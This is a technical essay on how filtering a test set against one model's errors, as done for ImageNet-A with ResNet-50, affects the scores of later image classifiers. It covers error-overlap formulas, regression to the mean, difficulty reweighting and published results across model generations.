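# Filtering a benchmark against one model, and how hard it stays for later models

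## How ImageNet-A was filtered and what its later scores leave open

ImageNet-A is a test set of 7,500 photographs for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it by downloading a very large number of photographs and keeping only some of those that a popular classifier got wrong. Most classifiers of that period got almost all of these images wrong, while the best recent ones get about nine in ten right. Researchers disagree about how to interpret that improvement, because the recent models were not used to choose the images, and one model's mistakes may be easier for other models.

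ImageNet, the parent collection, is a large set of labelled photographs that has long been the standard test of image classification. Its common version, ImageNet-1K, covers 1,000 classes and has a training set and a separate validation set of 50,000 images, on which researchers usually report results. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the labelled one. ImageNet-A was filtered using ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network (one that slides small learned pattern detectors across the image in each layer) that Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2016. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) put ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at 76% in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ResNet-50 because it was so widely used.

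ImageNet-A was designed to address a concern that ordinary test sets are too easy. ImageNet's photographs tend to be simple close-ups, and a model can often classify them correctly using a cue unrelated to the object. For example, cows usually stand on green pasture, so a model may learn to label any image with pasture "cow". Removing the images that a standard model classifies correctly removes many that it gets right through such shortcuts.

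In adversarial filtering, the builder of a test set gathers candidate items, runs a chosen model on them, and keeps only the items the model gets wrong, or at least discards those that are easy for it. The chosen model is called the target, or in some papers the adversary.

The milder form of filtering discards only the easy items, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues it was the normal one in language benchmarks. AFLite, a well-known algorithm of this kind, uses a fixed language model to turn each text item into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, and removes the items that the classifiers predict best. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) still uses AFLite, applying it to TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with 64 classifiers and repeated rounds of removal. Items of medium difficulty can survive AFLite but had little chance of entering ImageNet-A, because its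 builders sought only the hardest images.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

The builders first chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that mistaking one for another would be a serious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, discredits a classifier far more than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also tried to avoid rare classes, classes that have changed a lot in appearance since 2012 (iPod is their example), and classes that overlap, such as honeycomb and bee house.

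The candidate images for each class came from iNaturalist, a site where users post and identify wildlife photographs, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' labels and tags served as provisional labels. ImageNet's own test images would have been too few, because filtering would have left some classes with none.

The filter used two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K. The builders trained one of them further on just the 200 classes; they kept the other as a 1,000-class network and read only its outputs for those 200 classes. Each network classified ten crops of every image (in the usual scheme, the four corners and the centre, plus the mirror image of each). The filter removed an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

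The "single model" behind ImageNet-A is one architecture, ResNet-50, in two versions. Using many crops removes images that ResNet-50 would miss only because of an unlucky framing, so the remaining images are ones that the two networks fail on consistently.

Some confusions turned up far too often, Persian cat and lynx among them, so the builders allowed each confusion at most 15 images on the shortlist. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then went through the shortlist by hand and picked images that were clear, valid and showed a single class. The manual work on this set and a sister set took several months. For dragonflies the builders give the count at every stage:

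| Stage | Dragonfly images left | Share of the download |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | 100% |
| After the two ResNet-50s | 8,925 | 11% |
| After the cap of 15 per confusion | 1,452 | 1.8% |
| After manual selection | 80 | 0.1% |

Filtering with the ResNet-50s removed 89% of the dragonfly images, so most of that pool was easy. For this class at least, the difficulty of ImageNet-A comes from how the images were selected, not from where they were collected.

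The cap cut the surviving images by another 84%, which means that a few confusions made up most of ResNet-50's errors. After the cap, they no longer could, because if it applies to pairs of true and predicted class, the remaining 1,452 images must include at least 97 different wrong answers. ImageNet-A therefore over-represents ResNet-50's unusual errors. The last cut, from 1,452 images to 80, reflects the students' limited time more than a shortage of suitable images, since the builders thought they could have picked hundreds more.

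ImageNet-A as a whole also differs statistically from ImageNet. The Fréchet Inception Distance measures how far apart two image collections are in a neural network's internal features. It is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and about 50 between either of them and ImageNet-A. The larger figure combines the effects of the filter and of the change of source to Flickr and iNaturalist.

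### Two readings of the rise

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. Six years later, *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported 92.6% on ImageNet-A for a model trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images, slightly above the benchmark builders' estimate of about 90% for people. ImageNet-A is still in use, and *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its image recognition tests.

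The two filtering networks score zero, or very nearly, by construction. The fresh copy, which had the same design and training data but was not used for filtering, scored 2.17%, about two points higher. Accidents of a particular training run therefore account for very little of the difficulty. The comparison cannot show how much is due to blind spots that come with the architecture or with ImageNet-1K as training data, because the fresh copy shared both.

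Hendrycks and colleagues made the broader claim that their images transfer, meaning that images that fool the target model also fool models that played no part in the filtering. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design, scored around 2%. They concluded that image classifiers have shared weaknesses, and described several after looking through tens of thousands of candidate images. Models apply concepts too broadly, for example by labelling tricycles as bicycles. They also rely heavily on colour and texture, and associate a class with its usual surroundings, such as hummingbirds with hummingbird feeders. Transfer was not guaranteed. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that in language, items that fooled BERT, an early language model from Google, did not reliably fool even the weaker GPT-1.

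Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, while scores rose very steeply among models more accurate than ResNet-50. The unfiltered test sets in their study did not show this pattern. They compared it to results on SWAG, a filtered test of commonsense inference, where the best model scored 59% at publication and BERT reached 86% two months later. They concluded that filtering can create test sets that are "only hard for a specific (existing) class of ...".

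These positions conflict less than they seem to, because transfer is a matter of degree. Hendrycks and colleagues also counted their images as transferring to vision transformers, a newer type of network without convolutions, although the best of these reached 28.2%. That score is a failure compared with 90% but a fast recovery from 2%.

The evidence on each side also has a gap. Most of the models that failed alongside ResNet-50 had learned from the same ImageNet-1K photographs, so their shared weaknesses may come from that training data more than from image classifiers in general. The steep rise in scores among models more accurate than ResNet-50 could mean that the images are hard for ResNet-50 in particular, but it could also mean that they are hard in general and better models overcome them. Filtering the same pool with a different model of similar accuracy, then testing ResNet-50 on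 the result, would help distinguish these explanations. Taori and colleagues raised but did not answer the related question of whether AFLite combined with a ResNet-50 would produce the same pattern in later models.

### What could have raised the scores

There are four candidate explanations for the later gains, and all of them can be true at once.

Later models may score higher on ImageNet-A because it was filtered against ResNet-50 and not against them. ResNet-50 failed on some of the images because they are hard for any model, and on others because of a weakness specific to it. A later model without that weakness gets the second group right even if it is no better overall.

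A rising benchmark score normally suggests that models have become more capable. This explanation has good support outside ImageNet-A. In tests by Taori and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected and unfiltered test set. But greater ability does not obviously explain how quickly scores rose on ImageNet-A. Later models closed the gap slowly on the unfiltered sets, even though the initial drop there was smaller, whereas each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

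Exposure to similar data may also explain some of the later gains. A training set of billions of web images contains far more dragonflies at odd angles than ImageNet-1K does. It may also contain some of the photographs in ImageNet-A, which came from public websites. In early experiments, extra data helped only modestly. Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, which is about ten times as large as ImageNet-1K, and reached 11.41%. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A itself brought no clear gain on the remaining 20%. But ImageNet-21K has only about 14 million images, and a training set of 5.4 billion is almost 400 times as large, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of exposure at the present scale.

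In a later comparison, Bolya and colleagues held the data fixed at 2.3 billion image-text pairs, changed only the training recipe, and found that scores on ImageNet-A grew distinctly better with model size. More data therefore cannot fully explain the higher scores. Exposure to near-copies of the test images might still explain much of the improvement, since a better recipe could also help models learn more from near-copies already in the data.

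The remaining possible explanation is flawed items. If an image's label is wrong, a classifier that names the right object is marked wrong, and the filter keeps the image. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's validation images, whose labels people have since checked twice. One ResNet-50 gets a quarter of these images wrong, and 28% of those have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the validation images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) likewise estimates error rates for test sets derived from ImageNet at 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's own. Guo estimates that about 10% of the labels in the released ImageNet-A are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself, so the manual selection probably limited this problem.

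It is less clear how flaws would raise scores. A wrong label normally lowers a good model's score. It helps only if the model has learned the same labelling habits, or if the picture shows two objects and the model happens to predict the labelled one.

How many models are exempt from a test set's filtering depends on how the set was built. ImageNet-A's builders filtered it once, against one model, and everyone since has used the same images, so every later model is exempt. Other image benchmarks share this basic design. Guo lists several, including ImageNet-Hard, whose images CLIP (an image-and-text model from OpenAI) misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and ImageNet-D, whose computer-generated images four models misclassified.

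In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new items while a model answers them, and the builder keeps the items the model gets wrong. The writers can learn which kinds of items the model fails on and write more of them, which could make the set more specific to that model than filtering downloaded photographs would.

Dynamic re-collection means gathering new items in rounds, each aimed at a newer target model, so that the latest target is no longer exempt from the filtering. Unlike a fixed set, this allows a comparison between the new target and an equally accurate model that was not used in the collection. If the target does badly on the new round and the other model does well, much of the target's high score on the old set may have come from its exemption. If both do badly, the new items are harder for models in general.

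## What filtering on one model's errors implies for other models

Part of what happens to later models' scores is a matter of counting. Suppose the builder of a test set runs a target model, f, on a pool of items and keeps every item that f gets wrong. Another model, g, then takes the test. Let E(f) be the share of the pool that f gets wrong, and E(f,g) the share that both models get wrong. The filtered set makes up a share E(f) of the pool, and g fails on the part E(f,g), so:

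accuracy of g on the filtered set = 1 − E(f,g) / E(f)

(This derivation, like the ones below that build on it, comes from no cited paper. It needs nothing beyond counting.)

The target model scores zero on the filtered benchmark because the filter keeps only items it got wrong. Another model's score depends on how much its errors overlap with the target's, and its accuracy on the unfiltered pool does not determine that overlap.

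Suppose models f and g each get 900 of 1,000 items right, and filtering keeps only the 100 items that f gets wrong. On this filtered set, f scores 0%, while g's score depends on how many errors the two models share. If their errors are independent, g fails on a tenth of the filtered items, as it does on the rest, and scores 90%. If they share 80 errors (8% of the original pool), g scores 20%, and if they share all 100, it scores 0%. The gap between g's score and f's is the target penalty, the disadvantage of being the model used for filtering.

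### When a stronger model's errors are a subset of a weaker one's

In the limiting case, all models agree on which items are harder, and each model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Errors are then nested: a stronger model's errors are always a subset of a weaker model's. If g is weaker than f, or equally good, it fails on everything that f fails on and scores zero. If g is stronger, the errors they have in common are simply all of g's errors. Both cases fit in one line:

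accuracy of g on the filtered set = max(0, 1 − E(g) / E(f))

For a target that gets 90% of the pool right, the scores come out as follows.

| Accuracy of g on the pool | Filtered score, independent errors | Filtered score, nested errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 92% | 92% | 20% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

With nested errors, g scores zero on the filtered set until its accuracy on the pool passes the target's 90%. Each point it gains on the pool after that adds ten points on the filtered set, because the filter kept a tenth of the pool. Under this assumption, the filter doesn't penalize the target relative to equally accurate models, since they also score zero.

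The bend that Taori and colleagues saw in ImageNet-A scores at ResNet-50's accuracy is, if anything, evidence against the images being hard for ResNet-50 in particular. If the images had exploited only weaknesses unique to ResNet-50, weaker models would have done fairly well on them, and there would have been no bend.

The measured slope is weak evidence for nested errors. Ordinary classifiers get 90% or more on ImageNet's own images of the 200 classes, so nested errors would predict a slope of at least ten if those images had been the pool. Taori and colleagues measured at least eight, which roughly agrees. But their horizontal axis is accuracy on ImageNet's images, and the formula needs accuracy on the downloaded pool, which may well have risen faster or slower.

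Real models come fairly close to nesting on ordinary images. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared 66 ImageNet models pair by pair. Their measure, the dominance probability, is the share of images that the less accurate model of a pair gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Perfect nesting would make it zero. They found it below 9% for all pairs and below 5% for 76% of them. Two models with ResNet-50's accuracy of 76% and independent errors would have reached 18%. (Wrong labels add to the overlap, because every model that names the right object counts as wrong.)

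A few per cent sounds small, but filtering magnifies it. If D is the dominance probability of f and g on the pool, the general formula becomes:

accuracy of g on the filtered set = max(0, 1 − E(g) / E(f)) + D / E(f)

Suppose ImageNet's validation set were filtered to keep only the 24% of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies. ResNet-50 would score 0% on the filtered set. An equally accurate model with a dominance probability of 5%, meaning that it correctly classifies some images ResNet-50 gets wrong and these make up 5% of the full set, would score 21%. With a dominance probability of 9%, it would score 38%. So even if two models misclassify mostly the same images in the full set, the one used for filtering can score much lower on the filtered set.

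Newer models may fit the nested case less well. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as a model's accuracy on a shifted test set minus the accuracy usually reached there by models that do equally well on the standard test set. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images and stood out on this measure, makes different errors from earlier models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) supports the guess for effectively robust models in general, since it found that they break the assumption of low dominance probabilities. The link is loose, however, because one classifier built on CLIP had no effective robustness and still had a slightly higher average dominance probability than a model with 1% effective robustness. A model that makes different errors gains on a filtered set through the second term of the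 formula. It gets right some items that the old target got wrong and fails on others that the target could do, so its accuracy on the pool need not have risen.

Mania and Sra's main result also helps explain why filtered sets behave differently from ordinary new test sets. They proved that if errors are nearly nested and two test sets are close, the models' accuracies on one set are roughly a straight-line function of their accuracies on the other. "Close" means that each pattern of successes and failures among any three models is about as common in one set as in the other, excluding patterns where all three succeed or all three fail. From ImageNet to ImageNetV2, these frequencies rise by at most 38% or fall by at most 31%, give or take a point. Filtering against a target model with a 10% error rate makes every pattern in which the target fails ten times as common and removes every pattern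 in which it succeeds, so there is no reason to expect accuracies on the original and filtered sets to follow one straight line.

### Items that fooled the target by chance

So far we have assumed that a model either can or cannot do an item. But many items are borderline, and a model's result on them depends on luck. A trained image classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, but cropping the picture slightly differently or retraining the network from different random starting values may change the answer. A language model that samples its answers can give different ones from one run to the next.

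Items selected for a lucky or unlucky result look more ordinary on a second measurement, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose the target always gets 850 of 1,000 items right, always gets 50 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 100. It scores 90%, and the filter keeps the 100 or so items it got wrong, about half of which are even-chance items. A retrained copy of the target would then score about 25% on the filtered set with no gain in ability. If the builder keeps only items that the target gets wrong twice, the copy scores about 17%. If four failures are required, it scores about 6%.

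Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show that such false gains can look convincing. They reanalysed SkillsBench, which tests whether coding agents do better when given "skills", folders of instructions for a type of task. Most comparisons used three or fewer runs with the skill and as many without. A rule that used the score without the skill to decide whether to load it seemed to gain 2 to 3 points. When Zhang and Long shuffled the labels so that skills could have no effect, the rule still appeared to gain 4 to 7 points. They found no significant gain on fresh runs that weren't used in the decision.

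The standard remedy is to measure the selected problems again. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits claims of model self-improvement, used eight attempts per problem to select those a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, then measured them again with 128 attempts each. The average solve rate rose only from 52% to 55%, although many individual problems were further from the middle than they had first appeared. Some problems get into a middle band because the model was lucky and others because it was unlucky, so the errors partly cancel in the average. A filter that keeps only the target model's failures has much less of this cancellation, because the problems that get in by chance are nearly all ones where that model was unlucky.

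Filtering with human raters causes the same problem. For ImageNetV2, about ten raters judged whether each picture showed its class, and the builders matched the new images to ImageNet's by the share who agreed. Some images passed because that share was high by luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) used new raters and found that the share differed by about 5 points between the two sets. Models had scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the paper estimated the real drop at less than 3.6 points.

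ImageNet-A's ten crops and 15% confidence limit were an easy way to guard against such luck, because borderline images are mostly ones where the network gives the correct class a fair amount of confidence. These checks are probably why a newly trained ResNet-50 still scored only about 2%. But the limit also removes the images that a slightly better model would have been the first to get right. If errors were nested, a model would have to be clearly better than ResNet-50 before its score rose above zero.

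### Splitting a score by difficulty

A filtered set contains more hard items than its pool, which lowers everyone's score, and it also contains the target's particular failures. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, work out when the first effect can be undone. They split a model's accuracy by the difficulty of the items:

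accuracy = sum over difficulty levels h of (share of items at level h) × (accuracy on items at level h)

A model's accuracies at successive difficulty levels form its "characteristic curve." If a benchmark builder adds hard items but draws them at random from all the original items of that difficulty, the share of items at each level changes but the curve stays the same. One can then measure the curve on the harder set and weight it by the original shares to recover the accuracy the model would have had on the original data.

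They tested this on three collections of small images: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday objects). They measured each image's difficulty by its average error across many earlier models and grouped the images into five levels. In the simplest of their harder sets, half the images were sampled from the original data and half were the hardest images from a reserve. They trained networks on both the original and the harder sets, so their results include an effect of training that is absent with ImageNet-A, which is only a test set.

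On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained and tested on the original data scored 77%, and one trained and tested on the harder set scored 69%. Almost all of that eight-point gap came from the mix of items, because the second network scored 76.7% on the original data. The estimate from its curve was 76.4%. For a simpler network without convolutions, the gap was larger, 43% against 27%, and part of it came from a worse model, because the second network scored only 34% on the original data. The curve estimate was again close, at 33.6%, so the curves distinguished the two cases, which the headline gaps alone could not have done.

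The method has a condition that was not met in one of Mehrbakhsh and colleagues' own tests. In another version of the harder set, they gave every class the same number of hard images, which changed which images represented each level of difficulty. For the simpler network on the clothing pictures, the estimate from the curve was then 78.8%, while the true figure was 75.0%. ImageNet-A's cap of 15 images per confusion is a similar kind of adjustment.

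Filtering on one model's errors breaks the condition more directly. The target model gets some items of middling difficulty right and others wrong, and the filter keeps only those it got wrong, so the kept items are not a random sample from that difficulty level. The target's accuracy on the filtered set is zero at every level, and no reweighting can recover its true accuracy.

The effect of filtering on other models depends on what they have in common with the target. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are easy and 100 are hard, a typical model with 90% accuracy fails on 2% of the easy items and 82% of the hard ones, and different models' failures are independent within each level. Filtering on one such model's errors then keeps 18 easy and 82 hard items. Another model with 90% accuracy still gets 98% of the easy items and 18% of the hard ones right, so it scores 32% on the filtered set, and reweighting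 its curve gives back 90%. The condition of Mehrbakhsh and colleagues is sufficient, but stricter than necessary for this model. A close relative of the target would also fail on many of the 18 easy items, which would lower its curve and cause the method to underestimate its accuracy.

The example also separates two of the explanations for rising scores. A newer model that fails half as often at both levels gets 95% of the pool and 66% of the filtered set right, while the target scores zero on the filtered set. Any other model as accurate as the target would score 32 of those 66 points, and the other 34 come from the newer model's greater ability. That is a gain of about seven points on the filtered set for each point gained on the pool, even though the errors are far from nested.

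More elaborate methods of estimating difficulty do not remove the problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, also treat a score as performance at each difficulty, weighted by how many of the benchmark's items have that difficulty. They estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks with the simplest form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model one number for ability and each item one number for difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. This improves on a plain failure rate because it accounts for how capable the failing models are, but it has no term for a weakness specific to one model or family. Fitted to ImageNet-A, it would rank ResNet-50 lowest in ability, since ResNet-50 failed on every item.

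### Which measurements would tell the explanations apart

The easiest test is to retrain the target model. For ImageNet-A, this showed that very few images got in by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs of scenes and then trained on ImageNet-1K, hoping it would make different errors. It scored 1.56%. Because this network also finished its training on ImageNet-1K, it is unclear how much the scene photographs influenced it.

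Testing models from other families goes further, provided they are equally accurate on the pool. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, ran a similar comparison on language models. From 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday Taiwan, they kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check whether this was unfair to the seven, they left out one model at a time, repeated the selection with the other six, and tested the one left out. Models of middling accuracy scored within 3 points of the average of the other six, and Huang and colleagues concluded that the selection had almost no bias.

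Their figures suggest that a filtered benchmark is easier for a model left out of the selection than for an equally accurate model that took part. Gemma-3-27B, when left out, tied with the other six at 56.3%, although it was nearly 4 points behind them on the full set of questions. The filter was mild and discarded only the questions that every participating model answered correctly. Participating models therefore lost credit for every discarded question, whereas Gemma-3-27B had failed some of them, and those failures no longer counted against it. Counting those failures shows that it scored about 6 points higher than a participating model with the same full-set accuracy would have. Across the six models with published figures, this advantage ranges from 1 point for the strongest to 13 for the weakest.

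An even more informative test is to filter the same pool twice, against two equally accurate models from different families. If their errors are nested, both filters keep the same items. Otherwise, each model scores above zero on the set filtered against the other. These two scores must be equal because the models make the same number of errors, so together they measure only how much the errors overlap. A third model is needed to show where the weaknesses lie. If a later vision transformer does much better on the set filtered against a convolutional network than on the set filtered against an older transformer, some of its success on the first set is due to the target's family.

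The last test filters the original pool against a new model and gives the result to the old target. With nested errors the old model scores zero, since it fails on everything that the better model fails on. Any score above chance means that the new model has weaknesses the old one lacks, and the formula converts that score into points on the old set. In the example with easy and hard items, the old target would get 32% of the new model's errors right. Those items are 1.6% of the pool, which makes 16 points on a set that holds 10% of it. Higher accuracy alone guarantees the new model 50 of its 66 points on the old set, and it gets the other 16 only because the two models fail on different items. The comparison with an equally accurate model put the benefit of not being the target at 32 points. Both figures are correct, because 16 of those 32 points would also have come from higher accuracy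 alone.

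## ImageNet-A scores across generations of image models

Researchers have run hundreds of image models on ImageNet-A, and the published scores can serve as rough versions of some of these tests. They cover retrained copies of the model used to filter the benchmark, other networks of about the same accuracy, and newer models that also have scores on unfiltered test sets.

### Models close to the target

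Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s with identical architectures, trained only on ImageNet. The network with the original weights scored 0.03% on ImageNet-A, or about two of the 7,500 images. Only the filtering networks or very close copies should score that low, so the builders of ImageNet-A probably started from these weights. The same network, retrained in the ordinary way, scored 1.85%, close to the 2.17% that Hendrycks and colleagues got from their own retraining. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%.

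To see whether ResNet-50's architecture adds to the penalty, we can compare the retrained copy with other designs that also learned from ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a wide range of them:

| Model | What it is | ImageNet-A score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Eight-layer convolutional network from 2012 | 1.77% |
| ResNet-18 | Smaller relative of the target | 1.15% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional network with extra links between layers | 2.16% |
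| ResNet-50, retrained | Same design as the target | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | Deeper relative of the target | 6.05% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Same design, about ten times as many photographs | 11.41% |
| Res2Net-152 | ResNet-152 with redesigned building blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Vision transformer | 28.2% |

DenseNet-121 is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet, and its ImageNet-A score is almost the same as the retrained ResNet-50's. So for models of this accuracy and training data, sharing ResNet-50's architecture does not seem to lower a model's score. AlexNet's score also supports this, since a much older and weaker network is unlikely to share all of ResNet-50's peculiarities.

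The strict filter also removed ResNet-50's near misses, so it may hide part of the penalty to ResNet-50. A filter that kept every ResNet-50 error might have left a wider gap between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121.

Gavrikov and Keuper's data also allow a comparison between networks that have the same architecture and training photographs but learned by different methods. Several of their networks first learned without labels, by recognising that two distorted crops came from the same picture, and used ImageNet's labels only in a final stage. Two of these, SwAV and DINO, each scored 75.3% on ordinary ImageNet, slightly less than the retrained ResNet-50's 75.8%. On ImageNet-A they scored 5.5% and 5.2%. If networks weaker than the target failed on every image the target gets wrong, both would have scored zero, so they must get some of those images right. The effect is small, but it is well above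 the sampling error, which is only about a quarter of a point on 7,500 images. Among models that learned from ImageNet alone and are about as accurate as ResNet-50, the whole target penalty is somewhere between two and six points.

These results also raise doubts about whether the images are hard mainly because classifiers rely too much on texture. Hendrycks and colleagues had noticed that classifiers relied heavily on colour and texture. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this reliance with pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a bear with the texture of clocks. A model's "shape bias" is the share of its correct answers on these pictures that follow the shape. It is 0.96 for people and 0.21 for the original ResNet-50. If overreliance on texture were the main problem, networks with a stronger shape bias should do better on ImageNet-A. One network trained only on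 pictures with altered textures had a shape bias of 0.81 but scored 2.4% on ImageNet-A. The best of the 48 networks on ImageNet-A had a shape bias of 0.17, lower than the original ResNet-50's. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the misleading cues in ImageNet-A have more to do with shape. Their evidence is a correlation across networks that also differ in other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that later models improved because they stopped relying on texture.

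### The same architecture with newer training recipes

Ten of the 48 networks used newer training recipes, nine from timm (a widely used library of image models) and one from torchvision (PyTorch's image library). Such recipes typically train for longer and distort the training images more heavily. They raised ResNet-50's accuracy to between 77.6% and 80.3% on ordinary ImageNet and to between 6.4% and 16.7% on ImageNet-A.

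The best of these scores, 16.7%, is higher than the score Hendrycks and colleagues got by pretraining a ResNet-50 on ten times as many photographs. It also beats the 14.6% of Res2Net-50, a redesigned network, and comes close to the 19.1% of DeiT-small, a transformer, both of which are similar in size to ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues had concluded that changing the architecture was the most promising way to improve, because no single method of distorting the training pictures added more than about five points. They cautioned that DeiT's training included Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and had added about four points to a ResNet-50's score. Results from the newer recipes suggest that this caution was justified and that some of the apparent advantage of newer architectures came from training.

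A ResNet-50 can avoid many of the errors that the filter selected for, so those errors can't all come from its architecture. They depended at least partly on how people trained these networks in the late 2010s.

For the same ten networks, each point gained on ImageNet over the ordinary retrained ResNet-50 came with 1.4 to 3.3 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 points on the unfiltered photographs of ImageNetV2. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* reports similar ImageNetV2 gains for older classifiers. Between one with 63.1% on ImageNet and one with 77.2%, accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises from 48.3% to 65.1%, or about 1.2 points for each point on ImageNet, and the rate does not change near ResNet-50's accuracy of 76%.

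Taori and colleagues measured a rise of at least eight points, which looks much steeper mainly because their horizontal axis covers only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Good classifiers make few errors on those classes, so a one-point gain removes a much larger share of the errors.

The original ResNet-50 gets 24% of ImageNet's own images wrong. If those images are the pool and the axis covers all 1,000 classes, nested errors would therefore predict a slope of only about four. The ten networks stay below that, so the rise can be explained without any weakness specific to the target, at least for models that learned from ImageNet.

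Taori and colleagues may still be right that filtering can create sets that are hard only for a specific class of models, but supporting that conclusion requires models that match the target model's accuracy and do much better on the filtered images. ImageNet-trained models provide only a little such evidence, since SwAV and DINO score just a few points higher.

### Models trained on captioned web images

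The differences are much larger among models that, like CLIP, learned to match images with text from captioned pictures on the web. These models can classify a photograph by comparing it with the class names and picking the best match, without any training on ImageNet's labels, which is called zero-shot classification.

The table below combines Gavrikov and Keuper's results for ResNet-50 with zero-shot results from Bolya and colleagues. The zero-shot results are for SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two Google successors to CLIP, and for Bolya and colleagues' own Perception Encoder (PE). The last column shows what each model would score on ImageNet-A if its errors were nested with those of the original ResNet-50 and the filter had been applied to ImageNet's validation images.

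| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A if errors were nested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.2% | 63.1% | 0.03% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, timm recipe A3 | 77.6% | 65.0% | 6.4% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, timm recipe A1 | 80.1% | 68.7% | 11.0% | 17% |
| ResNet-50, torchvision V2 recipe | 80.3% | 69.6% | 16.7% | 18% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 76.2% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 0% |
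| SigLIP 2-B/16 | 78.2% | 71.4% | 55.0% | 9% |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 82.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% | 25% |
| PE-core L | 83.5% | 77.9% | 89.0% | 31% |
| PE-core G | 85.4% | 80.2% | 92.6% | 39% |

The nested formula's predictions are fairly close for the ResNet-50s, although the real pool consisted of other photographs. They are usually a little too high, as expected from a filter that also removed the target's near misses. For the web-trained models, the predictions are far too low.

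SigLIP-B/16, a small vision transformer trained on about 10 billion captioned images, is the most informative case because it matches the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, it gets 45% of the images right, while ResNet-50 gets almost none. Taken at face value, this gap would be a target penalty of 45 points, many times larger than any seen among ImageNet-trained models.

But models with equal accuracy on ImageNet may not be equally good at classifying the photographs from which ImageNet-A was selected. Part of SigLIP-B/16's lead also appears on ImageNetV2, which was not filtered against ResNet-50, and where it scores 6 points higher. By the standards of earlier models, that is a lot of effective robustness, meaning accuracy above what a model's ImageNet score predicts. Taori and colleagues estimated the predicted accuracy by fitting a straight line to 78 ordinary ImageNet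 models, after converting accuracies to log-odds, which stretches the ends of the scale. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the largest gains above this line on ImageNetV2 were around 2 points, and they came from models with much more training data.

We can allow for this lead by comparing SigLIP-B/16 with the ResNet-50 with the torchvision recipe, which does equally well on ImageNetV2 (69.6%, against 69.5% for SigLIP-B/16). If ImageNetV2 had been the pool and errors were nested, both would score about 17% on the filtered set. The ResNet-50 does score 17%, but SigLIP-B/16 scores 45%, so something else must explain the extra 28 points.

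Some of them may come from the choice of classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many that are hard to tell apart, such as closely related breeds of dog. A ResNet-50 was trained on about a thousand photographs of each class and has learned how the labellers told them apart, while SigLIP-B/16 has only the class names. ImageNet-A leaves out most such distinctions, so overall accuracy on ImageNet or ImageNetV2 probably understates how well SigLIP-B/16 can recognise ImageNet-A's 200 classes. Taori and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the classes, but Bolya and colleagues give no ImageNet accuracy for the 200 classes alone.

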